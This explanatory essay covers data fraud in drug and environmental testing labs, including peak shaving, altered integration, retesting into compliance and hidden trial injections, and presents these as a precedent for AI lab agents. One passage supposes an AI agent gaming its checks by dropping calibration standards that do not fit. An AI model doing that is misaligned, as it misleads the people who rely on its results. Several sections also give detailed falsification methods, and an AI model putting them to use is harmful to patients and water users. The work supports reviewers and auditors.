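# Data fraud in pharmaceutical and environmental testing laboratories as a precedent for AI laboratory agents

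## How a testing laboratory turns a sample into a pass or a fail

Pharmaceutical and environmental testing laboratories measure what a sample contains and compare the result with a limit. A drug company may not sell a batch until its laboratory reports that the batch holds the right amount of the active ingredient. The owner of a leaking fuel tank has to show how much benzene has reached the groundwater. Both pay for the measurement and usually hope it will fall on a particular side of the limit. For decades, some analysts and some of their managers have altered measurements when the drug or the water failed, so that it appeared to pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have written rules against this and punished some of the people who did it. Their experience is relevant to AI systems, which have begun to make some of the choices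 that analysts make.

### From the sample to the chromatogram

Much of this testing depends on chromatography, a way of separating a mixture into its chemicals. An analyst injects a little of the sample into a stream of liquid or gas that flows through a narrow column. Each chemical clings to the material inside the column to a different degree, so the chemicals come out one after another and pass a detector. A plot of the detector's signal over time, called a chromatogram, shows each separated chemical as a peak. The peak's timing helps identify the chemical, and the area under the peak shows how much of it there is.

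Suppose one sample is a drug powder and the other is groundwater from a monitoring well. A worker takes some powder from the batch, and an analyst weighs out a portion, dissolves it in a measured volume of solvent and fills a small vial. For the groundwater, a technician fills bottles at the well, chills them and sends them to the laboratory with a form that records the time and place. The laboratory has to finish the analysis within a fixed holding time because benzene and similar compounds escape or break down. The analyst also adds surrogates, compounds whose recovery shows whether the method worked on that bottle. One surrogate is typically used to check the results for 10 to 20 other compounds, according to *Promising Techniques Identified to Improve Drinking Water Laboratory Integrity* (2006), a report by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditors.

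To interpret a peak area, the analyst needs to know what area a known amount produces. The laboratory therefore calibrates the instrument with standards, which are solutions of known concentration. Later it runs calibration checks, measuring a standard again to see whether the instrument's response has changed. Drug laboratories also begin with a system suitability test, a set of injections that shows whether the equipment is fit for the day's work. A failed suitability test justifies discarding every injection that follows it, so an analyst who dislikes the sample results has a reason to want the test to fail.

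### From the chromatogram to the verdict

The chromatography data system (CDS), the software that runs the instrument, stores the raw signal and then integrates each peak by drawing a baseline under it and computing the area above that line. There is little room for disagreement about where the baseline belongs under a tall, isolated peak, but placing it requires judgement when peaks overlap or the signal drifts. An analyst can then place it by hand (manual integration) instead of leaving it to the software's fixed rules.

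The calculation that follows is short. For the drug powder it is

purity (%) = 100 × (sample area ÷ standard area) × (standard concentration ÷ sample concentration)

In an invented example, the limits are 98.0 to 102.0 percent. The analyst dissolves 50.0 mg each of the powder and the pure reference standard in separate 100 mL volumes. The standard gives an area of 1,000,000 units and the sample 972,000. The result, 97.2 percent, is only 0.8 percentage points below the lower limit but still out of specification (OOS), the trade's term for a result outside the limits.

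An analyst can cheat by slightly altering the steps that produce the result. Drawing a lower baseline that adds 0.9 percent to the sample's peak brings the result to 98.1. Recording the sample's weight as 49.5 mg instead of 50.0 mg brings it to 98.2, and so does overfilling the standard's flask by one millilitre, because the weaker standard makes the sample look stronger. *Data Integrity in the GxP Chromatography Laboratory*, a trade-journal series (Newton and McDowall, 2018), lists the false weight and the misfilled flask among the small changes that can push a result towards acceptance. Someone who sees only the final 98.2 cannot tell whether it came from a false weight, an overfilled flask or a good batch.

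The same tricks work in reverse for the groundwater. Federal drinking-water rules allow up to 5 micrograms of benzene per litre. If the well water measures 5.3, someone who wants it to pass needs a smaller sample peak or a larger standard peak. Cutting the sample peak by 6 percent is enough to bring the result under the limit.

Before reporting a result, the laboratory compares its quality-control checks, including surrogates, calibration checks and blanks (clean samples that should show nothing), with their limits. A second person then reviews the work. Newton and McDowall want the checking done in a fixed order: suitability test, standards, other checks and only then the samples. An analyst who sees a failing sample first has a motive to find fault with the run.

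### The decision points and the traces they leave

The table lists the steps that lead to a pass or a fail for each sample. The audit trail it mentions is a computer-generated record of who created, changed or deleted data, and when.

| Step | What the analyst or sampler can choose | What evidence of the choice remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and transport | Which well or part of the batch, which container, whether to sample again | Labels, custody form, temperature log if one travelled with the sample |
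| Weighing and preparation | Weight written down, volumes, dilutions, a little extra of the chemical | Balance printout and notebook; almost nothing once the powder has dissolved |
| Calibration | Which standards to run, which to keep, when to recalibrate | Stored standard runs and calibration files, with their times |
| Injection | Order of vials, extra injections, stopping a run early, file names and folders | Raw files, sequence list, instrument log, gaps in run numbers |
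| Integration | Position of the baseline, software settings, stretches of signal to ignore | Raw signal; earlier versions and reasons, if the audit trail was on |
| Calculation | Weights, purities and dilution factors entered; results left out | Entries in the CDS, which a reviewer can compare with the notebook |
| Quality-control checks | Which checks to report, whether to repeat one, grounds for rejecting a run | Stored results of every check, including the rejected ones |
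| Comparison with the limit | Whether to accept a failure or declare the test invalid | Record of the investigation and its stated cause |
| Review | How far to look behind the final value | Reviewer's signature and the time of signing |
| Report | Results, dates and methods to state | The report itself, set against the raw data |

The quality of the evidence varies widely from row to row. An outsider can integrate a peak again years later from a stored chromatogram, but once a powder has been dissolved, as Newton and McDowall point out, only someone who was watching at the time can verify what went into the flask. They describe sampling and preparation as mostly manual work that no regulator's data-integrity guidance covered when they wrote, and they recommend robots and barcodes. Agilent, which sells laboratory instruments and software, sponsored the collection in which their articles appeared.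 That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for automation somewhat, but it does not affect their point about the flask.

Newton and McDowall describe one of the gaps that automation creates. Some laboratories transfer weights from an electronic notebook to the CDS as files in a shared folder. Someone can change a weight in that folder, which may have no audit trail, and the analyst will trust the value because it arrived through an approved connection. A dishonest analyst can also overwhelm a reviewer with records by transferring and overriding data several times. A patient person could untangle the resulting audit trail in some hours, but most reviewers don't want to spend that long on it.

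The EPA Office of Inspector General divided the analysis of drinking water into 13 steps and asked five experts where it could go wrong. They identified 272 weaknesses and ranked sample collection, which happens mostly outside the laboratory's control, as the step most open to abuse. They attributed 64 of the weaknesses to intent alone and 31 to honest error alone, and said 175 could be either. Those 175 explain much of the difficulty in this field, because a misplaced baseline or a wrong date looks the same in the file whether the analyst was dishonest, tired or badly trained.

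### Who relies on the number

The drug company uses the result to release or reject the batch, and the FDA relies on the company's records when it inspects. More parties rely on a water result. The EPA sets the standards, but the states do most of the laboratory certification. The water system's operator uses the results to decide on treatment, and households rely on them when deciding whether to drink from the tap. In one fraud case, the EPA Office of Inspector General counted 1.8 million residents, 12 hospitals and 104 bottled-water companies among those the laboratory's work could have affected. The investigators could not determine the actual harm in such cases. As of 2006, nobody had tied a US outbreak of waterborne disease to laboratory fraud, though outbreak investigators do not generally check the laboratory's work.

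The EPA's working definition of laboratory fraud, quoted in *Laboratory Fraud* (Tinsley, 1999), a memorandum from the agency's Inspector General, is "the deliberate falsification of analytical and quality assurance results", in which "failed method and contractual requirements are made to appear acceptable". The falsification must be deliberate, and the definition covers quality checks as well as reported results. An analyst who honestly reports a benzene figure but fakes the calibration check behind it has therefore committed laboratory fraud. The Inspector General's office later used the term "inappropriate procedure" for cases where intent is missing or unproved. It means an unjustified omission or alteration that bypasses the quality controls and makes results look acceptable.

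### What an official finding does and does not allege

Accounts of laboratory misconduct draw on four kinds of official outcome, and they carry very different weight.

The mildest is the FDA's Form 483, on which an investigator lists any conditions seen during an inspection that may break the law. The investigator goes through the form with the company's management when the inspection ends. The FDA does not treat the list as a final determination that anyone broke the law. It considers the form, the full inspection report and the company's reply before deciding what to do.

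The FDA sends a warning letter only when it sees a violation serious enough to lead to enforcement if the company does not correct it. Even so, the agency's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) calls the letter "informal and advisory". The manual also tells staff not to include wilful false statements to the government, which are a felony, in warning letters. A letter that describes deleted chromatograms without using the word fraud is therefore evidence of poor practice, but does not establish whether the firm lied.

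A civil settlement ends a claim by agreement, usually for money. Laboratories often settle without admitting wrongdoing, so a settlement shows what the government alleged and what the laboratory paid. Only a criminal conviction, by guilty plea or by a verdict beyond reasonable doubt, establishes that a named person or company committed the crime charged. But convictions undercount the problem. The Inspector General's office noted that cases end without a conviction for many reasons, including that too little money is at stake, which it said was true of most laboratory fraud.

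### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

Some of the rules in this field go back to a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test, a different sort of laboratory near Chicago. It dosed animals with drugs and chemicals to see whether the substances harmed them, and its clients sent the results to the FDA and the EPA. Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, put the number of its toxicology studies at about 22,000. In June 1976 FDA staff went to check a 22-month rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen. They found missing original records, confusion over which animal was which, and tumours that the laboratory had not fully reported, according to the record of a hearing the next March, *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (U.S. Senate, 1977). A laboratory assistant later testified that he had watched his superior make up body weights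 for rats that nobody had weighed. A federal court convicted three former officials of the company in 1983.

The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in December 1978, citing poor studies that its inspectors had found during the 1970s. Industrial Bio-Test was one of several laboratories under suspicion at the time. The EPA linked its own rules to the company more directly, stating that it proposed them after learning of the allegations against Industrial Bio-Test (EPA, 1983). Both sets of rules govern safety studies. Routine tests of drug batches come under separate manufacturing rules, but these have much the same basic requirement, that records let an outsider reconstruct the work.

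### When software makes the choices

An AI lab agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans experiments, operates instruments or processes their data with little human intervention. Unlike ordinary laboratory software, which integrates peaks and calculates results by rules that a person has set beforehand, an agent decides what to do next based on what it has just found.

Two research systems show how much of the chain such agents can take over. Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built on the language model GPT-4 in 2023, planned chemical reactions and wrote the code that made a robot dispense the liquids. Those tasks cover much of the preparation row in the table, though people still carried the plates between machines. Robin, which the research organisation FutureHouse presented in 2025, proposed experiments, analysed the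 data and chose what to try next, while people did the bench work. Neither system was certifying drugs or water, but any agent that analyses results has to decide which data to keep, how to process them and whether to run the experiment again. Those are the choices that matter in the injection, integration and calculation rows.

Proxy gaming, a concern about AI agents that applies equally to people, means improving the measured indicator of success without achieving the goal it stands for. The EPA Office of Inspector General recorded a plain case found by Arizona's inspectors. A water sample had tested positive for coliform, bacteria that serve as a warning of contamination. At the request of the water system's operator, the laboratory's director tore up the result and let the operator send in a new sample, which improved the paperwork without changing the water.

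AI researchers call the same behaviour specification gaming when an AI system meets the literal terms of its task or reward but misses the purpose. An agent told to get the calibration to pass could drop the standards that do not fit the line. This would satisfy its instructions without making the instrument any more accurate.

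## Changing the peak area: manual integration and peak shaving

Integration gives an analyst a convenient way to change a result because it happens after the injection is over and the computer has stored the signal. The analyst can move a line on the screen in seconds without changing the stored signal. For about ten years after the Able Laboratories fraud of 2005, FDA inspectors looked mainly for deleted files and unofficial tests. As companies stopped those practices, the inspectors turned to peak integration, according to a column in the trade journal LCGC (2020).

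### How the software finds a peak

Software picks out the peaks in a detector's readings, usually by slope. Agilent's *Initial events, ChemStation integrator* describes an integrator in which a peak starts when the signal climbs more steeply than a set value, the slope sensitivity, and ends when the slope falls back below that value. Because noise also produces brief, steep climbs, the program keeps a running score, which goes up or down as it compares the signal's slope and curvature with the setting. It marks the start of a peak once the score reaches 15, as Agilent's *The peak recognition algorithm* explains. The program then draws the baseline from the start of the peak to its end.

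Changing the settings moves the peak's start and end points. A higher slope setting places them further up the sides of the peak, according to *Integration table items* in the manual from software maker DataApex. The line between them then encloses less area. The threshold, which separates real peaks from noise, also moves the two points unless a slope setting overrides it, according to another part of the manual. An analyst who raises the threshold to suppress noise may therefore trim real peaks unintentionally.

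The analyst can also confine a change to part of the run. Agilent's *EZChrom Integration events* describes timed events, some of which apply a setting only between a chosen start and stop time, so the software can integrate one peak differently from its neighbours. The most drastic is "inhibit integration", which switches integration off for a stretch of the run. A peak in that stretch stays visible on the trace but adds nothing to the result. Finally, the analyst can ignore the settings and drag the baseline into place by hand.

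### What a raised baseline removes

Suppose a drug may contain at most 0.10 percent of some impurity, reported to two decimal places, and a batch really contains 0.12 percent. A well-behaved peak is close to a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of elementary statistics. If its height is H and its width parameter is σ, the signal at time t from the centre is

h(t) = H · exp(−t² / 2σ²)

and the full area is Hσ√(2π), or about 2.507 Hσ.

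The analyst now raises the baseline to a horizontal line at one tenth of the peak's height. The line cuts the peak where exp(−t² / 2σ²) = 0.1, which is at t₀ = σ√(2 ln 10), or 2.146σ, on each side of the centre. The software counts only the area above the line and between those two points:

∫ from −t₀ to t₀ of [h(t) − 0.1H] dt ≈ 2.427 Hσ − 0.429 Hσ = 1.998 Hσ

That is 79.7 percent of the true area. Of the missing 20.3 percent, 17.1 points were in the strip beneath the line and 3.2 were in the two tails beyond its ends. The calculated impurity is 0.12 × 0.797 = 0.096 percent, which rounds to 0.10, so the batch passes.

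| Height of the raised baseline, as a share of the peak's height | Area removed | Impurity calculated (true value 0.12%) | Impurity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.117% | 0.12%, fails |
| 5% | 11.2% | 0.107% | 0.11%, fails |
| 10% | 20.3% | 0.096% | 0.10%, passes |
| 20% | 35.9% | 0.077% | 0.08%, passes |

In fact a line at about 6 percent would be enough, and it would be nearly impossible to see on paper. If the drug's own peak is 20 centimetres tall on a printout, an equally wide impurity peak at 0.12 percent is about a quarter of a millimetre tall. McDowall (2024), in *Ingenious Ways to Manipulate Peak Integration?*, lists printing at full scale among the ways to hide an awkward impurity. He wants reviewers to zoom in on screen instead of using printouts.

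### Why standards and samples need the same treatment

The calculation above assumes that nobody has altered the peak of the standard, which the software compares with the impurity peak. If the analyst also raises the baseline under the standard to a tenth of its peak height, both areas fall by 20.3 percent and the errors cancel. Shaving only the sample peak lowers the result by about a fifth, while shaving only the standard peak raises it by about a quarter.

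Much smaller differences can decide a drug's purity test. The batch in the previous section failed at 97.2 percent against a lower limit of 98.0. Raising the baseline under the standard's peak to 0.3 percent of the peak's height removes about 0.9 percent of its area, which brings the batch to 98.1 percent. On a peak 20 centimetres tall, the baseline moves 0.6 millimetres. The sample's chromatogram is unchanged, and the standard's looks ordinary. A reviewer has to compare how the two baselines meet their peaks, so McDowall recommends overlaying the chromatograms on the screen.

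Using identical settings for every injection removes most of this freedom, but a laboratory can still under-report a contaminant because a fixed threshold removes a larger share of a small peak than of a large one. Suppose the threshold is set at 10 percent of the impurity peak's height, and the same absolute threshold is applied to a standard peak ten times as tall. The standard loses 2.7 percent of its area, the impurity loses 20.3 percent, and the laboratory reports 0.098 percent impurity instead of 0.12 percent. To avoid this, the laboratory has to choose settings that work on small known amounts when it validates the method, before anyone has a batch to release.

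McDowall describes how an analyst can also use integration to make the suitability test fail in order to discard an unwelcome run.

### What inspectors found at Intas, Mylan and Dr Reddy's

McDowall's article draws on 13 Forms 483 from 2023 that another specialist gave him, along with some older ones. These forms show how integration goes wrong but can't show how often. One company, IPCA Laboratories, processed its standards with three different methods and its samples with a fourth.

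The best-documented case is at Intas Pharmaceuticals. The FDA inspected the company's plant in Gujarat, India, in November and December 2022 (FDA, 2022). Analysts were measuring an impurity in an injectable drug as part of stability tests, which track a product as it ages. For one sample, an analyst had added "fronting sensitivity" and "tailing sensitivity" factors, which affect the leading and trailing edges of a peak. The analyst applied them to the impurity but not to the impurity standard, which reduced the impurity's area relative to the standard's. Without the factors, the result rose to a level that would have required an investigation, according to the plant's general manager of quality control.

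In another test of the same batch, after 36 months in storage, the software's first integration gave an impurity level that called for an investigation. An analyst entered baseline points that forced the software to integrate at particular times, reprocessed the run and reported the new figure. Nobody investigated, and the company used the data to support a longer shelf life. In a different run, consistent reprocessing during the inspection changed an acceptable impurity result to an OOS one. The FDA redacted the numbers in the public copy, so outsiders cannot tell how much any of the results changed.

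Intas required analysts to write down their reason for any manual integration and the section head to initial it. But the company did not apply this rule to analysts who typed instructions into the software, although the effect was much the same. Its reviewers looked only at the final chromatogram, never at the one the software had first produced.

The FDA repeated the charge in a warning letter the following July, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 652067* (2023). It wrote that analysts had entered integration events that "yielded passing results" without adequate controls or justification. Intas replied that it had misunderstood what the agency expected. The FDA judged the reply inadequate, partly because the company had not offered to re-examine all its earlier data involving manual integration. The FDA did not accuse anyone of fraud in the letter. However, three altered results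 that all changed in the company's favor are hard to attribute to random carelessness, even considering that inspectors choose their examples. A second Intas plant received a letter in 2026, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 721151*, but it concerned poor investigations of failed tests and changes missing from an audit trail.

The evidence about Mylan Laboratories is thinner. Citing its 2023 Form 483, McDowall reports that the laboratory had reintegrated one sample 33 times, and he asks whether this was "integrating into compliance". He also quotes the FDA's complaint that Mylan had no procedure for keeping integration consistent between analysts or from day to day. Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a commercial summary of the form, reports that the laboratory was using capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field and produces similar traces. It adds that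 the laboratory relied heavily on manual integration in a method it had not optimised, and did not include or review every version of its traces.

Someone who integrates a sample 33 times may be trying to get a passing result, or may be struggling with a bad method. The inspection covered biological products, which often give many broad peaks. Newton and McDowall describe analysts who spend four to eight hours integrating a single test of this kind by hand, and think that better method development could cut this to as little as an hour. A full set of versions of the integration would help a reviewer tell the two explanations apart, by showing whether the analyst stopped at the best-placed baseline or at the first one that passed.

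The FDA (2023) found that a quality-control supervisor at Dr Reddy's Laboratories had used the inhibit function to prevent integration of an unknown peak. The peak appeared in a test of enantiomeric purity, which checks that a drug contains the right one of two mirror-image molecules. The company's procedure allowed inhibiting integration only for peaks that come from the blank or the placebo, but this peak did not appear in the blank, and nobody had tried to identify it.

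McDowall writes that the peak was missing from the standards as well as the blank, which would suggest that something in the sample had produced it. But the FDA's form records the peak in the standard injections too, though not in the suitability injection, which the company had prepared from the same material. This makes the peak's origin harder to explain, and a contaminated solution is one possibility. It doesn't excuse the supervisor, because the company needed to identify the peak before deciding to ignore it.

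Inhibiting integration has proper uses. The solvent often disturbs the detector signal at the start of an injection, and analysts don't need the area of that disturbance. Newton and McDowall accept the function for solvent peaks and early instability, as long as the validated method specifies it. They contrast this with Divi's Laboratories, which received a warning letter in 2017. Its software was set to ignore four periods in a test for unknown impurities. Such a test is meant to find peaks that nobody predicted, so every period of inhibition needs a very good reason.

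### Shaving and enhancing quality checks

In environmental laboratories, the standard example of improper integration involves quality-control peaks rather than sample peaks. Peak shaving means improperly removing area from a peak, and peak enhancement means improperly adding it. EPA's *Chromatographic Peak Integration Procedures* (2000), written for a contract laboratory that supports the agency's emergency responders, gives the example of using either one to make failed calibrations, surrogates or internal standards appear to pass. An internal standard is a compound that the analyst adds in a known amount to each injection as a reference for the others. The document illustrates shaving with a peak that has lost its tail, another whose baseline is too high and a third with both faults. It illustrates enhancement with a peak that includes some of the surrounding baseline.

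Altering a quality check affects every sample that depends on it. Suppose a detector has lost a quarter of its response to benzene since calibration, and the rules allow a loss of 20 percent. The calibration check comes back at 75 percent of its expected value and fails. The analyst then adds 7 percent to the peak's area, which raises the result to 80.25 percent, so the check passes and the day's work can go ahead. A groundwater sample that contains 6.0 micrograms of benzene per litre will read 4.5, below the federal limit of 5, even though the analyst integrated the sample's own peak honestly.

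An analyst can manipulate a surrogate's peak in a similar way. If a laboratory must recover at least 70 percent of the surrogate and recovers only 66 percent, adding 7 percent to the surrogate's peak area makes the result pass. The low recovery may mean that the analyst lost part of the sample during preparation, and the client will never learn of it. The EPA Office of Inspector General found altered calibrations and manipulated surrogates in the fraud case that potentially affected 1.8 million residents.

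State agencies' definitions of shaving differ slightly. *Procedures for Ensuring Defensibility of Manual Integrations* (2016), guidance from Virginia DCLS, the division that accredits the state's environmental laboratories, defines shaving as removing area from a peak that the software had already integrated acceptably, and calls the opposite practice "peak juicing". Georgia EPD's environmental laboratory (2021) uses "peak shaving" for any manual removal of a legitimate part of a peak. It says that overlapping peaks sometimes require a little shaving, but forbids shaving a peak to pass a quality check.

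The Virginia definition is easier to apply because a reviewer can look at the software's integration and decide whether it needed correcting, without guessing what the analyst was thinking. Georgia's rule comes closer to what makes the practice wrong, but an analyst's purpose is hard to prove from a chromatogram. North Carolina DEQ (2010) avoids the question of purpose by listing signs a reviewer can look for, such as a baseline that runs above or below the signal, a wrongly identified peak, or selectively adjusted integration events.

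### When an analyst should redraw a baseline

Laboratories need manual integration because the software makes mistakes that would give a wrong answer if left uncorrected. It may split one noisy peak into two, merge a peak with its neighbour or miss a peak. If the signal drifts to a new level partway through a run, the software may keep measuring from the old one. Virginia DCLS therefore tells laboratories they must integrate manually when the software misses the right peak, treats it inconsistently or picks the wrong one.

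Integrating overlapping peaks can take a lot of judgement. When two peaks of similar size partly overlap, the analyst can separate them with a vertical line at the lowest point between them. A small peak on the tail of a large one may need a sloping line beneath it instead. EPA asks the analyst to consider the shape of the underlying peak and include all its area while leaving out interference and noise. A correction is defensible if it restores a smooth bell shape, but not if it cuts off an obvious tail. In less clear cases, two competent analysts may draw different lines.

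Samples from a leaking fuel tank can be harder still, because petrol and diesel contain many hydrocarbons and a laboratory may have to report the total area of a whole region of the trace instead of one clean peak. Virginia lists such totals as a legitimate reason for manual integration. For borderline cases, North Carolina may ask for supporting evidence, such as a duplicate, a diluted sample or a second column that separates the chemicals differently. Sometimes the laboratory has to report the figure as an estimate.

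Honest analysts disagree most about the smallest peaks. McDowall describes a laboratory that trained its staff and then had them all integrate the same set of chromatograms. They agreed closely on the main drug peaks but could differ on impurities near the lowest measurable amount. Always starting with automatic integration resolved much of the difference. In early 2024, McDowall doubted that AI would settle the matter, because someone would still need good data and enough understanding of integration to train it.

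### Separating judgement from manipulation

McDowall distinguishes manual intervention, where the analyst changes the settings but the software still places the baseline, from manual integration, where the analyst places it. He would allow intervention on any chromatogram if the analyst applies the same change to every file in the run. He would restrict manual integration to difficult cases such as impurities and complex mixtures, with the laboratory documenting the reason when it validates the method. Even intervention deserves suspicion in a routine purity test, because a validated method on a sound instrument should produce a main peak that the software can integrate without help.

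The distinction is useful but easy to abuse. In LCGC's *The Question of Chromatographic Integration in Data Integrity*, a contributor warns that people can adjust the automatic settings until the software does what they would have done by hand. The typed baseline points at Intas had that effect. McDowall objects to FDA letters that demand a procedure only for manual integration, and wants one that covers all integration. Intas supports his case, since its rule for manual integration did not control the typed events. The most important condition in his scheme is that a change must apply to the whole run, because it's much harder to make one failing sample pass with a setting that also alters the standards, the blanks and every other sample.

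The official procedures largely agree on the remaining safeguards. The software integrates the peak first. If its result is wrong, the analyst records why, and the laboratory keeps both the original and corrected integrations. Virginia requires the analyst and a reviewer to initial and date both. The EPA procedure also calls for a supervisor's approval, a copy showing the entire peak and its baseline, and the letter M beside every manually integrated value. Newton and McDowall suggest sending manual changes to a senior scientist who knows the test well enough to judge them.

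These records help only if a reviewer looks at them. *FDA Warning Letter to Contract Testing Laboratory in Uruguay* describes a quality unit that reviewed printed results with no sign of manual integration, although analysts had integrated sample peaks by hand. Even with a complete record, the reviewer still has to look at the peak and decide whether the software's baseline needed to move and whether the new one is right. Virginia reminds its laboratories that documenting a manual integration does not make it acceptable.

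## Repeating the test until it passes

An analyst can get a failing batch through without adjusting any baselines, by testing it again. Repeated measurements of the same powder vary, so a batch slightly below its limit will sometimes test above it. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) uses the term "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until it passes and then disregarding the failures without scientific justification. Every measurement may be genuine, but the laboratory misleads the client by reporting only the one that passed.

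### How repetition turns a failure into a pass

Suppose each test passes with probability p, and the tests are independent. One test fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

P(at least one pass in n tests) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, tablets must contain at least 95.0 percent of the labelled amount of drug, but a batch contains only 94.0 percent. Test results scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. A passing result must be at least one standard deviation above the true value, which happens 16 percent of the time if the errors are normally distributed. An analyst who runs five tests has a 58 percent chance of at least one pass, and one who runs ten has an 82 percent chance. The first pass takes about six tests on average.

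The first result above the limit will average about 95.5 percent, 1.5 points above the true content, so it won't look borderline. Repeating the test also makes a pass much weaker evidence that the batch is good. A good batch that contains 97.0 percent passes a single test 98 percent of the time, about six times as often as the bad one. If the analyst can test up to ten times, the good batch is almost certain to pass, but the bad one also passes 82 percent of the time.

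Real repeats are seldom fully independent. If an analyst injects the same vial five times, all five results share any mistake in the weighing and dilution, and tests that use the same standard share any error in that standard. Suppose the one-point standard deviation combines a shared error of 0.8 points with a separate error of 0.6 points that changes with every test. (The squares of the two add up to 1.) The chances of a pass then fall considerably:

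| Errors in the repeats | One test | At least one of five | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| Mostly shared (0.8 shared, 0.6 separate) | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Entirely shared | 16% | 16% | 16% |

A dishonest analyst is therefore more likely to get a passing result by preparing a fresh solution or switching instruments than by injecting the same vial again. Shared errors can also mislead an honest laboratory, because five matching results from one badly made solution look like strong confirmation but provide little more evidence than one result.

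### What an average can hide

Averaging can be legitimate. If the laboratory decides in advance to average five independent tests, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.45 points, and the bad batch passes about 1 percent of the time. But averaging is a problem when it hides a difference that matters.

The FDA gives two examples for a drug with limits of 90 to 110 percent. In the first, a laboratory gets a failing result of 89, then retests and gets 90 and 91. The average is 90, which passes, but the retests tend to confirm the low result. In the second, the results are 80, 85 and 105. These also average 90, but they vary so much that they may all be unreliable. In both cases, the FDA wants the laboratory to judge the batch on the individual results.

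Averages are even worse in a test of content uniformity, which checks whether every tablet or capsule holds about the same dose, because a patient who takes a weak capsule gets no benefit from a strong one in the same bottle. A laboratory also should not dismiss a low capsule as a statistical outlier, since the test is meant to find outliers. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-18-69* (2018), Apotex Research, a drug manufacturer in Bangalore, excluded one weak capsule as an outlier, recalculated the spread without it, got a passing result and blamed an "unknown lab error". By the time it investigated, the company had already used the batch in a study of how the body absorbs the drug.

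The FDA also found that Apotex had been replacing original results with retests under a separate procedure, which kept the failures out of its out-of-specification (OOS) system. Employees said they had retested one sample because they didn't want to show a customer low results.

### Trial injections

An analyst can check whether a batch will pass by injecting some of it unofficially before the official test. If this trial injection passes, the analyst runs the official test. If it fails, the analyst can prepare another solution or try another remedy, and the official record will not contain the failure.

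The FDA described several laboratories that repeated tests until they passed, in letters reproduced in Unger Consulting's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2016). At Apotex Research, inspectors found a folder named "WASH" that held 3,353 injection results. Managers said the folder was for injections of blank solvent to rinse the column, and an analyst said it contained no results from samples or standards. But some of the results appeared to come from samples, and the analyst then confirmed that one of them, titled "19", was a trial injection of tablets, run before their official test in December 2013. It showed an unidentified impurity above the limit, which nobody had investigated or reported.

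Apotex suggested that the analyst might have picked up an old vial by mistake. The FDA was unconvinced because the explanation relied on what he remembered six months later. Many of the 3,353 results may really have been rinses, so they can't all be counted as secret tests. There is stronger evidence from one tablet's dissolution test, which measures how fast the drug dissolves. The laboratory had neither processed nor reported 2,803 of that test's 44,643 injections, or about 6 percent. Apotex replied that it had found no intentional attempt to replace failing data with passing data. The FDA answered that it was concerned about the disregarded failures and that the company had focused too much on intent.

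Managers at Micro Labs, another Indian company, admitted that trial injections had been frequent but said they had stopped in February 2014, when a new procedure took effect. Inspectors found a trial injection from the following March, and the laboratory had overwritten the original data from it. Earlier, analysts had run three injections named "TEST" and stored them in a folder named "Trial", on a computer without an audit trail. The results exceeded the limit for an unknown impurity when the company calculated them during the inspection. For a different product, analysts had run a whole set of samples 14 minutes before the official set, and several of the earlier results were low.

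Hospira's plant in Italy kept its trial injections in a folder named "Test", where analysts could delete them. When one sample failed a uniformity test, the laboratory ran it again on a different instrument without opening an investigation, and somebody later deleted the files. Analysts at the Indian company Wockhardt appear to have hidden trial injections by labelling them as standards, according to an FDA letter quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

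Bioanalytical laboratories, which measure drugs in the blood of study volunteers, have had similar problems. In July 2011 the FDA told drug companies that it could not rely on several years of work by Cetero Research in Houston. The agency cited false dates and times for sample preparation and apparent manipulation of preliminary "prep" runs to meet the acceptance criteria.

Most of these companies offered an innocent explanation. Hospira said it had used the folder to prepare its columns and check whether the system was ready. Analysts do need to check this, because a column gives unsteady results until the liquid and temperature have settled. But they can do so by injecting a standard, which doesn't reveal whether the batch will pass.

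The FDA made this distinction explicit in August 2019, when it said that trial injections of samples are never appropriate (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Adds New Q&As to Lab Controls Section of CGMP Guidance*). McDowall explains that a laboratory may still condition its column if it does not use a sample from the batch, follows an approved procedure and keeps all the data. The rule is easy to enforce because an inspector has to establish what was in the vial, but not why the analyst injected it.

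### Spoiling a run that has gone badly

An analyst needs a reason to discard an official run that shows a failure, and an instrument fault is a good reason. McDowall describes how someone could create a pump leak, which distorts and delays the peaks, so that the chromatograms seem to show a genuine fault. He tells reviewers to check whether the instrument's logbook records a repair and whether its dates match the data files. Deliberately failing the suitability test also gives the analyst a reason to discard the run.

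The analyst can also start a run and abort it if the first one or two results are bad. A search of the database will find such runs, but somebody then has to find out why each one stopped, which could take a while. McDowall cites an inspection of Aurobindo, an Indian manufacturer, where the software had logged 6,337 error messages in about a month of 2022, including 411 instrument failures and 13 runs stopped by an error or by a user.

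McDowall names no laboratory that staged a fault, and the figures from Aurobindo don't show that anyone there did. A laboratory with 13 instrument failures a day may have bad equipment, but failures that frequent also give a dishonest analyst an excuse to discard almost any result. When the FDA criticised another Apotex plant in 2014, the company attributed the cases partly to failed suitability parameters and equipment malfunction, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Apotex hit with warning letter on troubled API facility in India* (2014). Either could be a proper reason to repeat a test, if the laboratory had recorded it at the time.

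Repetition can make a suitability test pass as well. One laboratory's procedure called for six injections of a standard, according to an FDA letter excerpted by Ofni Systems, a software company. An analyst made seven and permanently deleted the last. The analyst told the inspector that people there routinely made extra injections and deleted any they did not like. Reprocessing one run many times, as Mylan did, gives an analyst a similar choice of results without new injections.

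### The Barr decision

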